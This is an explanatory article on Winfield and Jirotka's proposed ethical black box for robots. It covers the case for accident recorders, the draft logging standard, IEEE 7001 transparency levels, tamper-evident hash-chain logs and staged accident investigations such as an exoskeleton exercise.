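# The ethical black box: Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for flight recorders in robots and AI

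## What Winfield and Jirotka proposed, and why

An ethical black box (EBB) is a device or software module that securely records time-stamped data on what a robot sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can work out why an accident happened. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory of the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposed it in July 2017 at Towards Autonomous Robotic Systems (TAROS), a conference at the University of Surrey. In their paper, *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), they called for robots and autonomous systems to have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield (2017) wrote in a blog post of the same title that every robot should have an EBB as standard.

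Winfield (2019), in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, explained the need for a recorder with an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor of her home. Her care robot, which should have called for help, is wandering about with no apparent purpose, and doctors find bruises on her legs that fit a collision with it. Her family could learn whether the robot knocked her down, and why it raised no alarm, only if the manufacturer chose to help, and the manufacturer might itself lack the means to investigate. By then Winfield wanted the law to require a recorder in "all robots (and some AIs)".

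### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, according to the short history that Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, give with their draft open standard for the device. The early recorders stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the state of components, conditions inside and outside the aircraft, and the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot. Manufacturers build the casing to survive impact and fire, and paint it bright orange. The nickname "black box" goes back to the Royal Air Force of the late 1940s, where it meant navigational instruments. (Engineers also use it for a system whose inner workings nobody can see, which is a different matter.)

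Road vehicles have a smaller version of the flight recorder, called the event data recorder. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) report in *Robot Accident Investigation* that an aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a high-speed collision, but it would often be too little for a robot, because a sensor might fail in the morning and the user might not be harmed until the evening.

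### The device and its name

Winfield and colleagues describe every intelligent robot as having sensors, a process that makes decisions using the sensor data, and actuators, meaning the motors and other parts that act on the world. The EBB records data from all three. Suppose a robot turns left in a corridor and hits someone. The log should contain the sensor readings just before the turn, the decision to turn (ideally with the reason for it), the command to the wheels, and what the wheels actually did. An investigator can then tell whether the sensors missed the person, the robot made a bad decision, or the motors failed to carry out the command. Storage is finite, so once it is full, the newest entries replace the oldest.

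Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield insisted that the EBB must not interfere with the robot's operation. A recorder that could influence the robot would be another possible cause of an accident. Designers might want a robot to answer "Why did you just do that?" from its own log, but its control system would then have to read the recorder, which Winfield and colleagues concede violates the principle.

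The word "ethical" refers to the ethics of the people who deploy the robot. Winfield and colleagues explained the name in a 2020 footnote: "Because it would be unethical not to have one." The name doesn't imply that the robot reasons about right and wrong, though it is easy to read it that way. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which extends the device to AI systems in general, lists choosing "ethical metrics" among the difficulties of designing one. Most of what Winfield and Jirotka want the device to record is ordinary engineering data.

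An early idea may have encouraged the misreading. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an EBB that also records the internal states of an "ethical governor", a module that checks a robot's possible actions against ethical rules and modifies or blocks them. An investigator could use such a log to follow the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before a wrong choice. Few robots have any such reasoning to record, and the case for the EBB does not depend on those that do. *Machine Ethics*, a survey that credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the earliest practical proposal for a governor, counts only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots.

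### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from the abstract of 2017 and the paper of 2020, the argument runs as follows:

1. Accidents with robots are inevitable.
2. Without a record, investigators cannot find out why an accident happened.
3. Without the causes, nobody can establish accountability.
4. Without accountability, the public will not trust robots.

The safest of these claims is that accidents will happen. Winfield and colleagues cite a US count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, when most robots worked in factories, behind safety cages and under trained operators. Social robots, a term they stretch to include driverless cars, have neither protection. They move among children and frail people, in untidy and constantly changing homes, and their users get little preparation. They can also cause other kinds of harm, such as deception and over-reliance. It is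 hard to dispute that some of these robots will cause accidents, but data on robots that interact with people are too scarce to show how often. Winfield and colleagues knew of one case, in which a security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, only because a newspaper reported it. The case for putting a recorder in every toy depends on how serious the accidents will be, and showing that they are inevitable doesn't establish that.

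Investigators can find some causes of a robot accident without a record from the robot, because they also have witnesses, photographs, physical damage and maintenance histories. Winfield wrote in 2017 that accidents without such a record are "impossible to properly investigate", but the joint paper of 2022 says "difficult, if not impossible", which is better. A Finnish study that Winfield and colleagues cite analysed 25 severe accidents with robots and manipulators between 1989 and 2006, before anyone had proposed an EBB, and identified causes such as inadequate safeguarding and inattentive operators. In their own later version of the care-robot story, the woman explains that she fell after climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, which the robot's log does not record. The log does explain the robot's silence, which no witness could do, because a bystander can describe a robot's movements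 but cannot see what its sensors registered or which action its software selected.

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, wrote that the EBB would "greatly facilitate (although not guarantee)" the discovery of why a robot made a particular decision. Their qualification matters most for robots that run on neural networks, whose decisions may stay opaque even with a complete log of inputs and outputs.

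The 2017 paper cites a federal report on a crash that bears on both points. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, used the car's data to establish that the driver-assistance system Autopilot was on, that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did nothing to avoid the collision. The driver's last recorded action, which a witness could hardly have reported, was to raise the cruise-control speed to 74 mph less than two minutes before impact.

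The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its own findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car had no event data recorder of the kind described in federal rules, which did not require one. Its data was stored in the control unit, and no tool on the market could read it, so investigators, the NTSB noted, had to rely on Tesla to supply it in usable form. Winfield criticizes this dependence on manufacturers, which arose here even though the data existed. The NTSB recommended a standard format for reporting data from automated vehicles, and wanted investigators and regulators to have ready access to the data a car had captured.

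The crash supports the argument less well on accountability. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as parts of the probable cause. It also found that design limitations of Autopilot had played a major role, as Lowy (2017) reported for the Associated Press. Dividing responsibility among two drivers and a manufacturer requires a judgment about what each owed the others. A log can't show, for example, how far a carmaker must guard against a driver who stops paying attention. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, which supports the EBB, warns in a footnote that transparency is not the same as accountability.

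A legislature can also assign liability before anyone knows the cause of a crash. The same paper mentions a plan by Germany's transport ministry to make the manufacturer of a self-driving car ultimately liable. Such a rule settles who pays, but the premise still holds for explaining the crash and preventing the next one, because the rule helps with neither.

Aviation is a poor model for this part of the argument, because air accident inquiries exist to prevent a recurrence. Winfield and colleagues stress that such inquiries are separate from any attempt to assign blame, and that in major air accidents the information may not be used to punish individuals or support legal claims. The same separation lets staff within airlines and hospitals speak openly about mistakes. Yet in their 2017 abstract, Winfield and Jirotka recommend the recorder as an essential part of "establishing accountability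 and responsibility". One log could in principle serve both purposes, but a manufacturer that expects its own data to be used against it in court has a reason to record less.

The last premise, about trust, has the least evidence. In a 2014 Eurobarometer survey that Winfield and Jirotka cite, 64% of respondents had a positive view of robots, down from 70% in 2012. Among those with experience of robots, the figure was 82%. So people can think well of robots that carry no EBB, although a favourable survey answer does not show that their trust would survive a fatal accident. Winfield and Jirotka fear a public rejection like that of genetically modified food in Europe in the 1990s. They attribute trust in airliners to good design, tough certification, and investigations that the public can see and believe to be impartial. A recorder contributes to such investigations, provided that someone other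 than the manufacturer can read it.

These weaker premises support a weaker conclusion. A recorder makes an explanation more likely, and an explanation helps with accountability and trust but does not guarantee either. That is still a good reason to fit a recorder wherever serious harm is possible and the cost is low.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

A flight recorder adds little to the price of an airliner, airlines operate comparatively few aircraft, and a regulator already supervises the crew, the maintenance and the airspace. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* adds that an aircraft, unlike a road vehicle, keeps to a strictly defined corridor, and that a malfunction in the air can kill hundreds of people, while a miscalculation on the road may kill nobody. A household robot is cheap, comes in many designs and works in homes that regulators do not inspect.

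The quantity of data also differs. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* cites a report in a footnote that Google's self-driving car gathered nearly 1 gigabyte a second. At that rate, 30 seconds of data would take up about 30 gigabytes, and 17 hours, the recording length of a modest flight recorder, would take up about 61,000 gigabytes. An EBB for such a car would have to sample, compress or omit data, so someone has to decide in advance what an investigator will need.

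Some of these objections have fair answers. Winfield and Jirotka expect a separate standard for each field of use, such as driverless vehicles or drones. The 2022 draft specifies a software module, so makers of cheap robots need not pay for an armoured box. Cars are also a closer precedent than aircraft because they are numerous and varied, most belong to private owners, and the motor and haulage industries already use data recorders more than anyone else outside aviation. But neither precedent supplies an investigator for robot accidents. When Winfield and colleagues asked in 2020 whom to call after an accident with a social robot, they found no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch and, in many settings, nobody to turn to except the manufacturer.

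### The privacy objection

A flight data recorder documents professionals at work, whereas a recorder in a care robot would accompany its user around the home all day. The draft standard has fields for camera frames, microphone clips and the user's commands, but no privacy rules. In the invented case of 2020, the log also shows where the woman and anyone else in her flat are. Some of those people never agreed to live with a robot, and a user with dementia may be unable to consent. Winfield and colleagues list infringements of privacy among the ethical hazards of robots, and in the same sentence propose adding the lack of data logs for accident investigation. They do not say which concern should take priority. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also leaves how to protect the data as a question for research.

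Police, insurers or relatives can later ask to see the data an EBB stores, so it affects privacy even if the robot's cameras and microphones would run without it. Designers could leave out sound and pictures, which the draft makes optional, but they would lose some of the most informative evidence. They could also overwrite the data after a short time to limit how much of anyone's life the recorder holds.

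Aviation has lost evidence because recordings were kept too briefly. Cockpit voice recorders, which store the crew's conversation alongside the flight data, long kept only two hours. AVBrief's *Final Rule Issued For 25-Hour CVRs* describes the NTSB's frustration at losing recordings of several serious incidents, including the near-landing of an Air Canada jet on a taxiway full of airliners in San Francisco. The aircraft had survived and then flown on or stayed powered, so the recorder had written over the evidence. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a final rule requiring 25 hours of audio on newly built airliners. A near miss with a robot would raise the same problem, because people may not think to save the log until much later.

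Pilots' groups objected that the rule would turn a safety tool into a means of surveillance. Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* reports that the FAA replied that existing protections confine the recordings to safety investigations. Winfield and Jirotka's best answer is probably the same, to record what an inquiry needs and let the law restrict who may use it and for what. But the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, pointed out that the law requires the NTSB to protect the recordings and does not stop airlines or others from disclosing them, according to One Mile at Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*. For a robot in the home, the restriction would have to bind the manufacturer and the care provider as well as the investigator.

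## Choosing what to record and building the recorder

How much an ethical black box should record depends on what investigators may need to find out and on how much harm the robot could do. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns the choice into a scale. It grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of the standard and give these levels for accident investigators, in a shortened version for robots:

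1. The robot carries a device that captures the situation around it before and during an accident, so that investigators can play it back.
2. The robot keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs.
3. The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes the robot's high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

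The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. Winfield and colleagues thought level 1 would be easy to provide and level 2 would not be technically challenging, although many robots had no such log. Level 4 is harder because the reasons are inside the control system, and a robot's ordinary programming interface doesn't usually give access to them.

A manufacturer can comply with IEEE 7001 without doing anything for investigators. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, and level 1 for users is a manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to report the level for each group. They say the level should be chosen through an ethical risk assessment of the product.

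### Two invented products

RoboTED, the first of their two worked examples, is a teddy bear with Wi-Fi, cameras for eyes, touch sensors, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. Cloud software lets it recognise speech and hold conversations. A risk assessment had found that the toy kept no log, and recommended adding a recorder. With one, RoboTED reaches level 2 for accident investigators.

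That is probably enough for the physical hazards in the assessment, such as a fall over the bear. It may not be enough for the psychological ones, which include addiction to the toy and a child's belief that the bear cares for them. If the bear said something harmful, an investigator might have the child's words and the bear's reply but no record of why the bear said it, because level 2 doesn't require a record of decisions and the software that chose the reply runs on a remote server.

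The other example is nextVac, a maker of household vacuum cleaners that plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. It uses the standard to write a specification before design begins and chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It does not consider levels 4 and 5 essential because the robot will have few behaviours and will not learn.

This is a good reason for level 4. If a robot follows a small set of fixed rules, an investigator who has the sensor readings and the decision can usually work out which rule applied. A neural network would have no such rule to look up. The reason is weaker for level 5, since even a simple robot produces thousands of records a day and somebody has to read them.

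Level 1 of the specification also conflicts with nextVac's promise that the log will contain no personal data. Level 3 includes the playback of level 1, and a camera in a hospital corridor films patients and staff. The company would probably have to reconstruct the scene from distance readings instead, which show that something was in the way but not who or what it was.

### The draft open standard

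When the 2021 paper appeared, level 3 referred to something that robot makers did not yet have. Carmakers had a standard for event data recorders, but Winfield and colleagues knew of none for robots in general. The draft that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 is a candidate. It specifies three types of record, all written as text:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder, and a responsible person with contact details.
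- One "data data" record gives the number of entries in the log, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the recorder will write next.
- The "robot data" records, which make up most of the log, hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

The draft has no rule for stopping the recorder from overwriting its oldest entries after an accident, so someone has to copy the log or switch off the recorder in time.

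Each field in a record begins with a four-character label. The field *actD* holds the value the robot demanded of a motor or other actuator, and *actV* holds the value the actuator reached. Other fields cover touch, infrared and temperature sensors, gyroscopes, accelerometers, battery level, sound clips, camera frames, and the user's commands with the robot's replies. The field *decC* holds a numeric code for the robot's decision and a text string, which may be empty, giving the reason. A record also gives the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, because the two may differ.

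The draft's example of a robot data record comes from a two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, while the other six read 0.05. The decision code is 0020 and the reason is "obstacle detected". According to a comment beside the entry, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator can check the stated reason against the readings, and here they agree because two sensors registered something.

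The same record would leave an investigator with several questions. It gives the wheels' actual angles but not the demanded ones, so nobody could tell whether the wheels turned as commanded. It omits the robot's own time, which the draft requires. The log records the left turn only as the code 0020, with the words "turning left" in the comment, and the draft lets the manufacturer or operator decide what the codes mean. There is no field for a list of codes or for the position of sensor 6 on the robot's body. Investigators would have to ask the manufacturer for this information, and Winfield proposed the EBB partly to end that dependence. The robot's serial number is also optional, so in a care home with several identical robots the log might not show which one it came from.

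The draft's largest gap is that every sensor, actuator and decision field in its table of robot data is optional. A recorder that wrote only the times, the size of the record and a checksum every two seconds would conform to the draft. It would fail level 2 of IEEE 7001, which requires a record of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, and would therefore fail level 3 as well, despite following an open standard. Some fields have to be optional, because a robot without a camera cannot log pictures, but the draft could require a recorder to log every sensor and actuator that its robot has and to list them in the meta data record.

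### How often to record, and how much space it takes

The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds, or less often. The recorder logs user commands whenever they occur.

At one record every 2 seconds, a robot makes 43,200 records a day. The example record is about 250 characters, so a day's records take about 11 megabytes. Pictures need far more space. The draft's sample log has images of 307,200 bytes, and one image every 10 seconds adds up to about 2.65 gigabytes a day. The recorder writes each byte of an image as two hexadecimal characters, doubling the total to 5.3 gigabytes. This estimate is high, because 307,200 is the number of pixels in a 640-by-480 picture, and JPEG compression would normally make the file smaller. Even so, a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold six days of pictures, or eight years of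 motor and sensor records.

Storage limits therefore don't justify sampling the motors so slowly. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second travels a metre between two records, and it could bump into someone and back away without either record showing the contact. Ten records a second would reduce that distance to 5 centimetres and take up 216 megabytes a day, less than a tenth of the space the pictures need.

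A robot produces much more data than the draft would keep. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) reports that a recording of all 20 data streams from the navigation software of a TurtleBot3 grows by about 1.4 megabytes a second. The TurtleBot3 is a small research robot that runs on ROS, the most widely used software framework in robotics. The 2017 paper's figure for Google's self-driving car is about 700 times higher, but its origin is doubtful. BuzzFeed News' *Here's What Google's Self-Driving Car Can See* attributes a figure of 1 gigabyte a second to Bill Gross of Idea Lab, who gave no source.

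| Data recorded | Space for 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Motors and sensors, every 2 seconds | 11 MB |
| Motors and sensors, 10 times a second | 216 MB |
| One image every 10 seconds | 2.65 GB (5.3 GB in hexadecimal) |
| All navigation data of a TurtleBot3 | 121 GB |
| Google's car at 1 GB a second | 86,400 GB |

### The prototypes

Winfield began coding a recorder in 2021 for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. The work is part of RoboTIPS, the project in which he and Jirotka are developing the EBB. He describes on Robohub a Python data structure with fields for two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code, such as 2 for "turn left". A designer could add an angle and a reason.

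He wanted a module that would work on any robot, so only the data structure and the function that fetches the data need rewriting for a new one. On the e-puck, this function was meant to send a request over the network to a server on the robot, which would reply. The logged data flow only from the robot to the recorder, as the principle of a passive recorder requires, but the requests travel the other way, and the robot spends some processing time answering them. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a robot black box with a similar division, in which a configuration file lists each robot's data sources and filters convert the data to a common form.

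By May 2022 the project had also built and tested a recorder for MiRo, an animal-like robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The post gives no measurements of either prototype. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a later EBB logged data from a wearable robot.

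Winfield called the 2022 draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The project presented the standard to a UK parliamentary group at a roundtable. In its account of the event, Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute links to the 2022 draft and mentions no later version.

### Making the log tamper-evident

The draft defines an EBB as a system for "securely recording" data, but the only protection it specifies is a checksum, a short number that the recorder computes from the contents of each record. If a fault in the memory changes a character, the checksum no longer matches. The draft calls for a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function but doesn't say which one. One of its tables allows four characters for the checksum, and others allow eight hexadecimal characters, half the sixteen that a 64-bit value needs.

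Such a checksum offers no protection against deliberate tampering, whatever its length. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer wants to hide that the robot's sensors detected the victim. The engineer can edit the readings, run the same function on the altered record, and replace the old checksum with the new one. Deleting a whole record is about as easy, because each checksum covers only its own record and the engineer can also correct the total in the data data record.

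A hash chain makes this harder by tying every record to the ones before it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that give the same number. For the record *m*ᵢ, the recorder computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. A change to record 500 changes its hash, and so changes the hash of every later record.

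The engineer could still recompute all the hashes from record 500 onwards. To prevent this, the recorder regularly signs its latest hash with a private key and sends it to someone outside the manufacturer's control, such as a regulator or an insurer. The signature shows which recorder the hash came from. After an accident, an investigator recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the deposited hash. The outsider receives only hashes, not the log, so the deposit adds little to the privacy problem of a recorder in the home.

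Overwriting the oldest records, as the draft describes, complicates the check because it removes the first links of the chain. An investigator can instead start from a deposited hash, as long as the log still contains every record that came after it.

### What tamper evidence costs

White and colleagues built a recorder of this kind for ROS 2, the current version of the framework. They worried, among other things, that a robot and its manufacturer might together cut or alter the log after an accident. In their design, the recorder and the robot must both sign each deposit. The deposits go to a blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain together without trusting one another. In tests on a computer with an Intel i7 processor, the recorder lost about as many messages as the standard ROS 2 recorder and put a similar load on the processor.

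For the TurtleBot3, depositing one hash per data stream every second would use an estimated 110 kilobits a second of network capacity, about 1% of the rate at which the log grows. Depositing every hash would use about 400 kilobits a second. A recorder can safely skip some deposits because each hash depends on all the earlier messages in its stream. With fewer deposits, investigators can still detect an alteration but have more trouble locating it.

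Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, save bandwidth in a riskier way. Their ROS 2 recorder stores hashes on the public blockchain Ethereum, and they report minimal impact on the robot's performance. But their algorithm adds only every *n*th message of a data stream to the chain, so when *n* is greater than 1, someone could alter the messages in between without breaking the chain.

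Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, tested a hash-chained log on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Li altered, deleted, swapped or duplicated records in 412 trials, and the software detected every change. The chain added only 1.72% to the size of the log.

Li's prototype was slow, though, taking 52 seconds to write 500 records, because it checks the entire chain before adding each one. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a recorder adding one entry every 2 seconds would fall behind in less than three hours. This is a fault of the prototype, and Li suggests ways to avoid rechecking the whole chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), a hash-chained log for office work done with AI, records about 44,600 events a second on a single processor core, whereas the TurtleBot3 produces about 1,000 messages a second.

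Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which kinds of tampering a chain misses. Their recorder is for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with tools such as databases. It needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. It also failed to reveal a fork, where an operator shows different people different versions of the log. With hashes on a public blockchain, the recorder detected every case.

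A public blockchain may cost too much for a cheap robot. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the price at $2.30 per 100,000 events, on a low-fee network with one deposit for every 100 events. At the draft's rate of 43,200 records a day, that is about a dollar a day, too much for a toy. One deposit per 1,000 records would cut this to about ten cents a day, but could leave the most recent half hour of records unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler when everyone has agreed in advance whom to trust. A regulator could name such a service for robots, which would make the blockchain unnecessary.

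### What a hash chain cannot prevent

A chain preserves whatever the recorder receives, including false data. If a dirty sensor reports a clear path, the log will contain an authentic record of that false reading. The same happens if the manufacturer's software sends wrong values, and an EBB that depends on the robot's controller for its data cannot independently detect the error. A chain also cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental boundary of software-based auditing.

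An intruder who takes over the robot or steals the signing key can add convincing false entries from then on. Earlier entries remain safe if their hashes are already stored elsewhere. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) uses a file system that similarly can authenticate a log only until malicious code gains full control.

Anyone with access to the robot can also destroy the log. The deposited hash would still prove that a log had existed, which might embarrass whoever destroyed it, but nobody can recover the records from a hash. Recovering them requires a second copy of the data, and keeping that copy outside the home brings back the privacy problem that depositing only hashes avoids.

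People also trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, a protection that no calculation on the data can supply. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log from the operator's own software to a logbook written by the crew, who may be honest and careful but are not independent. For AI agents, the paper proposes a separate hardware component that attests to the software writing the log. The 2022 draft allows an EBB to run inside the robot's own controller and leaves the design of any separate hardware out of its scope.

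## Investigating an accident with the log

The ethical black box was one half of what Winfield and colleagues proposed in 2020. The other half was a procedure for using it after an accident. Winfield and colleagues took it from aviation and health care, where investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what has to change so that it doesn't happen again. For robots, they propose four stages:

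1. Investigators gather evidence, including witness statements, photographs, details of the building and its routines, and the robot's log.
2. They establish the facts and arrange them in a diagram of causes called a why-because graph. If a causal claim depends on a witness's memory, they look for physical evidence to support it.
3. They draw conclusions from the graph.
4. They recommend changes to prevent a recurrence.

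Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed the why-because graph for accidents in complex systems of people and machines. Investigators put the accident at the top and work downwards, adding whatever led to each event. They include things that should have happened but didn't, such as a call for help that the robot never made. A link is wrong if the effect would have happened without the cause, so they check each link by asking whether it would. Investigators can prove formally that a finished graph is correct, but a proof can't correct a false statement or a faulty sensor reading.

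### Rose's fall and the missing alarm

Winfield and colleagues try the method on their invented case of Rose, who falls from a chair in her kitchen. The two accidents at the top of the graph are her fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Nothing the robot did leads to the fall.

The alarm could have started in four ways, and all of them failed. The robot was too far away to hear Rose. Its own sensors did not detect her fall. The sensors in her flat could not alert the robot because it had lost its wireless connection to the hub that links her devices. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

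The log shows that the connection dropped in and out over the previous 24 hours and that the robot's camera and navigation sensors produced erroneous data. It doesn't show what was wrong with the sensors, but the cleaner reported wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably explains the fault. The log also contains the robot's spoken requests for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand.

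The check on causes works well for the bracelet. If Rose had worn it, its signal would have gone through the same hub and the alarm would still have failed. Undamaged sensors on the robot would not have helped either, because the robot could not have passed on the alarm without the connection. The recommendations therefore put a backup link through the mobile phone network first and advice to the cleaner about disinfectant last. An investigator who applied the check mechanically might drop the bracelet and the damaged sensors from the graph, but Winfield and colleagues sensibly keep both, since they could matter next time.

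Since they also invented the evidence, the case can illustrate the method but cannot test it.

### The exoskeleton accident

The RoboTIPS team ran a better test in February 2024, staging an accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kilos and has a motor at each elbow. It responds to electromyography (EMG) sensors, which detect electrical activity in the wearer's muscles.

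The recorder stored 12 values every second. Four were readings from muscle sensors, one for each biceps and triceps, and two were the control decisions that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small computer in the exoskeleton sent the data by Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved it. On the day, a fault the team had not planned kept the muscle readings out of the log.

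Winfield and colleagues describe how volunteers acted out the story in a room fitted with shelves and boxes. They had no lines to learn, and only the man wearing the exoskeleton knew the whole plot. "Paul" is stacking boxes in a warehouse while "Mike" supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Against his manager's advice, Paul goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. For safety, the team cut the power to the exoskeleton when Paul was not lifting anything.

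Two investigators, also volunteers, arrived after the performance knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people, including a representative of the manufacturer, and then read the log. They decided they had two accidents to explain.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle. This suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in that conclusion. A recorder that takes one reading a second could also miss a shove, which can take less than a second. Paul could have pushed from the shoulder with his elbows still, and the log had no data on his shoulders.

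The investigators were highly confident about the second accident. All the values in the log went to zero when Paul fell, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Paul's manager had suspected that he was too upset to control it properly, but the log supported Paul's account that the device had stopped responding.

The investigators recommended that other workers keep a minimum distance from the wearer and that a manager's instruction to stop work be binding. They also recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load when the power fails and, because of the unplanned fault, an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

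### Reading the log

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. Later in the same paper they report that a log full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed, which is the more careful reading. A motor in a heated room is not at zero degrees, so the temperature zeros show that something was wrong with the data, but not which device had failed. The agreement between the log and the witnesses settles the matter. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and the paramedic found it too stiff to move Paul's arm.

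The remedy from the debriefing is a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat stops while the recorder keeps writing, the robot has probably failed. The recorder therefore needs its own power supply, as the laptop had, and a way to detect a lost connection. The 2022 draft standard does not include a heartbeat entry.

The investigators, neither of whom was an expert on exoskeletons, also had trouble understanding the data on muscle signals and control. They asked for a visualisation tool that could plot values over time or play back the robot's movements. IEEE 7001 includes such tools only at its highest level for accident investigators. The experience in Bristol suggests that they should be included at a lower level, since this log had only 12 values a second and both investigators still found it hard to read.

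Looking back, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they could then have asked more precise questions. They also saw a danger in this, since a log can be persuasive but incomplete. An investigator who had already seen data showing that the arms were still might have questioned Mike as though he were lying. A reasonable compromise would be to hear each witness's free account first, then read the log, and then go back with specific questions.

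### What the staged accidents can prove

Nobody can tell from the exoskeleton exercise how much the log added, because it was a single case with no comparison group. Another pair of investigators, with the same witnesses but no log, might also have suspected a power failure from what Paul and the paramedic said. The researchers could have tested this by staging one accident for several teams and giving the log to only half of them.

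The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, also had ties to the project. He was a specialist in accident investigation who had co-written the 2020 framework. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), which Macrae also co-wrote, had set out a plan for an investigation team that included none of the project's researchers. The result is still informative because Macrae did not know the plot, but investigators new to the method might have found it harder to use.

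The first staged accident, in 2022, was a version of Rose's case with a Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child. In the April pilot, which Winfield describes on his blog, five colleagues from the laboratory were the actors and two researchers from Oxford were the investigators. All the actors were men, so Rose was renamed Ross. The full version followed on 15 July with five volunteers and two investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. Both pairs of investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, according to RoboTIPS (2025). In the June 2023 scenario, a girl had become addicted to a robot dog, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, and the investigators again found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour.

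Witnesses may miss much of what a robot does. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online in November 2020. Each played a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor, while a researcher narrated the scene and showed drawings of it. In the scene, the robot moved closer and said it could not connect to the internet. Minutes later, several participants did not mention that it had spoken or moved, even when the researcher asked about it. People on a video call may pay less attention than people in a real emergency, so the study can't show how often this would happen in one, but it gives a reason to record what a robot says as well as how it moves.

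### Who controls the log

In the staged accidents, the project ran the recorders and gave the investigators the data. After a real accident, the manufacturer may hold the log and may have a reason to keep it private.

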